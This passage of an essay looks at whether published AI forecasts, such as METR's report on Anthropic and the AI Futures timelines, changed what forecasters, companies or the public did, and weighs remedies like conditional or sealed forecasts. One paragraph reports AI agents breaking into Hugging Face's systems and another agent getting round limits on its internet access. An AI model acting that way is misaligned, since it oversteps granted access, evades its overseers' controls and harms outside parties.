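The clearest effect is on other forecasters, who changed their forecast after a measurement was published. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change in their forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of the speed-up they now inferred from METR's findings at less than 4 per cent.

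The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. In his view, much of the information was old but now came from a new source. This is an example of the credibility condition, since people who discount what a company says about itself may believe an outside group that has seen the company's data.

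There is much less evidence that forecasts have changed what companies or governments do. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September it paused training again, after an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access. These incidents are enough to explain both pauses, whether or not forecasts played a part.

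On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The Indian Express describes this as a response to hacking by AI agents. His essay also discussed AI's growing ability to build its successors, so expectations about the future may have influenced him too. But METR's report and the new AI Futures forecast cannot have prompted his call, because they appeared almost two months later. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

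Years of reading forecasts may have made company leaders take the incidents more seriously. Testing this would require comparing similar companies that had similar incidents, some of them led by people who had never read such forecasts. Those leaders would be hard to find.

The general public seems to have reacted weakly. In a post about reactions to its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project stood by its prediction that only 4 per cent of people would name AI as the most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. In August 2026 it reported that its biggest error had been in predicting AI's salience to the public, because the survey it had chosen showed no progress, although it thought people were paying AI much more attention than a year before.

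Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that share prices also dropped sharply in November 2026. He gives no cause, and new AI models and mathematical results came out in the same weeks, so the drop isn't evidence that investors were reacting to a forecast.

Comparing a forecast with events cannot show whether the forecast changed them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July, and in November Lifland and colleagues thought that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. These figures measure only the scenario's accuracy. If the scenario made companies hurry, progress would have been even slower without it, but nobody observed what would have happened had it not been published.

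An older forecast is easier to interpret. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario on the forum LessWrong that correctly predicted sweeping controls on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The post is very unlikely to have led governments to restrict chip exports, so that correct prediction is better evidence of foresight than a similar one would be now that journalists and AI companies follow his forecasts.

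### What the remedies cost

Conditional forecasts can stay right when people react to them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within two years without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The overall chance is 35 per cent. If the forecast alarms readers and the chance of a slowdown rises to 80 per cent, the overall chance falls to 20 per cent. The overall forecast is now wrong, but both conditional forecasts may still be right, provided that readers do not also spend more money on AI.

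But such forecasts, like the famine warnings, may never be tested. Lifland and colleagues assume no "substantial deliberate slowdown" and, in the same post, urge the industry to pause. If companies pause for a year, the forecast will no longer apply. If a few companies pause for several weeks and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, people will argue about whether those pauses were substantial. The forecasters could avoid some of this by defining the condition in advance, for example as no pause of more than three months at any leading company, though newspapers may still leave the condition out of their headlines.

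Forecasters could instead state how they expect people to respond and publish a date that allows for that response. In the invented example, they would say "2032, because we expect investors to hurry". Readers could then dispute the assumption. But forecasters have little basis for estimating how many months the response will add or remove, and the assumption is itself a prediction that people may act on. If forecasters announce that the public will hardly react, people who would join a campaign only if it were large may stay at home.

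An agreed rule would make the response easier to predict. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text and proposed it as a way to help companies pace development. If companies promised to slow down when such a measure reached a stated level, forecasters could account for the promise. They would still have to judge whether the companies would keep it, as investors do with a central bank's promises.

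A sealed forecast tests the forecaster's skill more fairly than a published one, but it can't warn anyone. Sealing a forecast about AI also wouldn't show what happens when nobody hears any forecast, because forecasts about AI are already widespread, including in the text AI models learn from. It could only isolate the effect of publishing one more forecast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but said that the public now had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details might give competitors "a road map".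 Rivals could use these technical details regardless of what they expected about the future. Redacting them did not limit the effect of the headline that progress had doubled, which still reached rivals and investors.

Publishing several scenarios reminds readers that the outcome depends on what people do. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has one ending in which companies race ahead and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. But the endings don't come with probabilities, so readers may give them equal weight or remember only the more dramatic one. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a post from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, called the race ending the only realistic one and said the other contained "wildly optimistic miracles." On that view, readers who think modest caution would probably lead to the slowdown ending could become complacent.

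The exact forecast sometimes matters less than the argument about it suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20, with a median of 2040 for full automation. They still agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonizing China if it would need a global treaty. If governments' response function is flat between those two figures, publishing one rather than the other would not change their policy.
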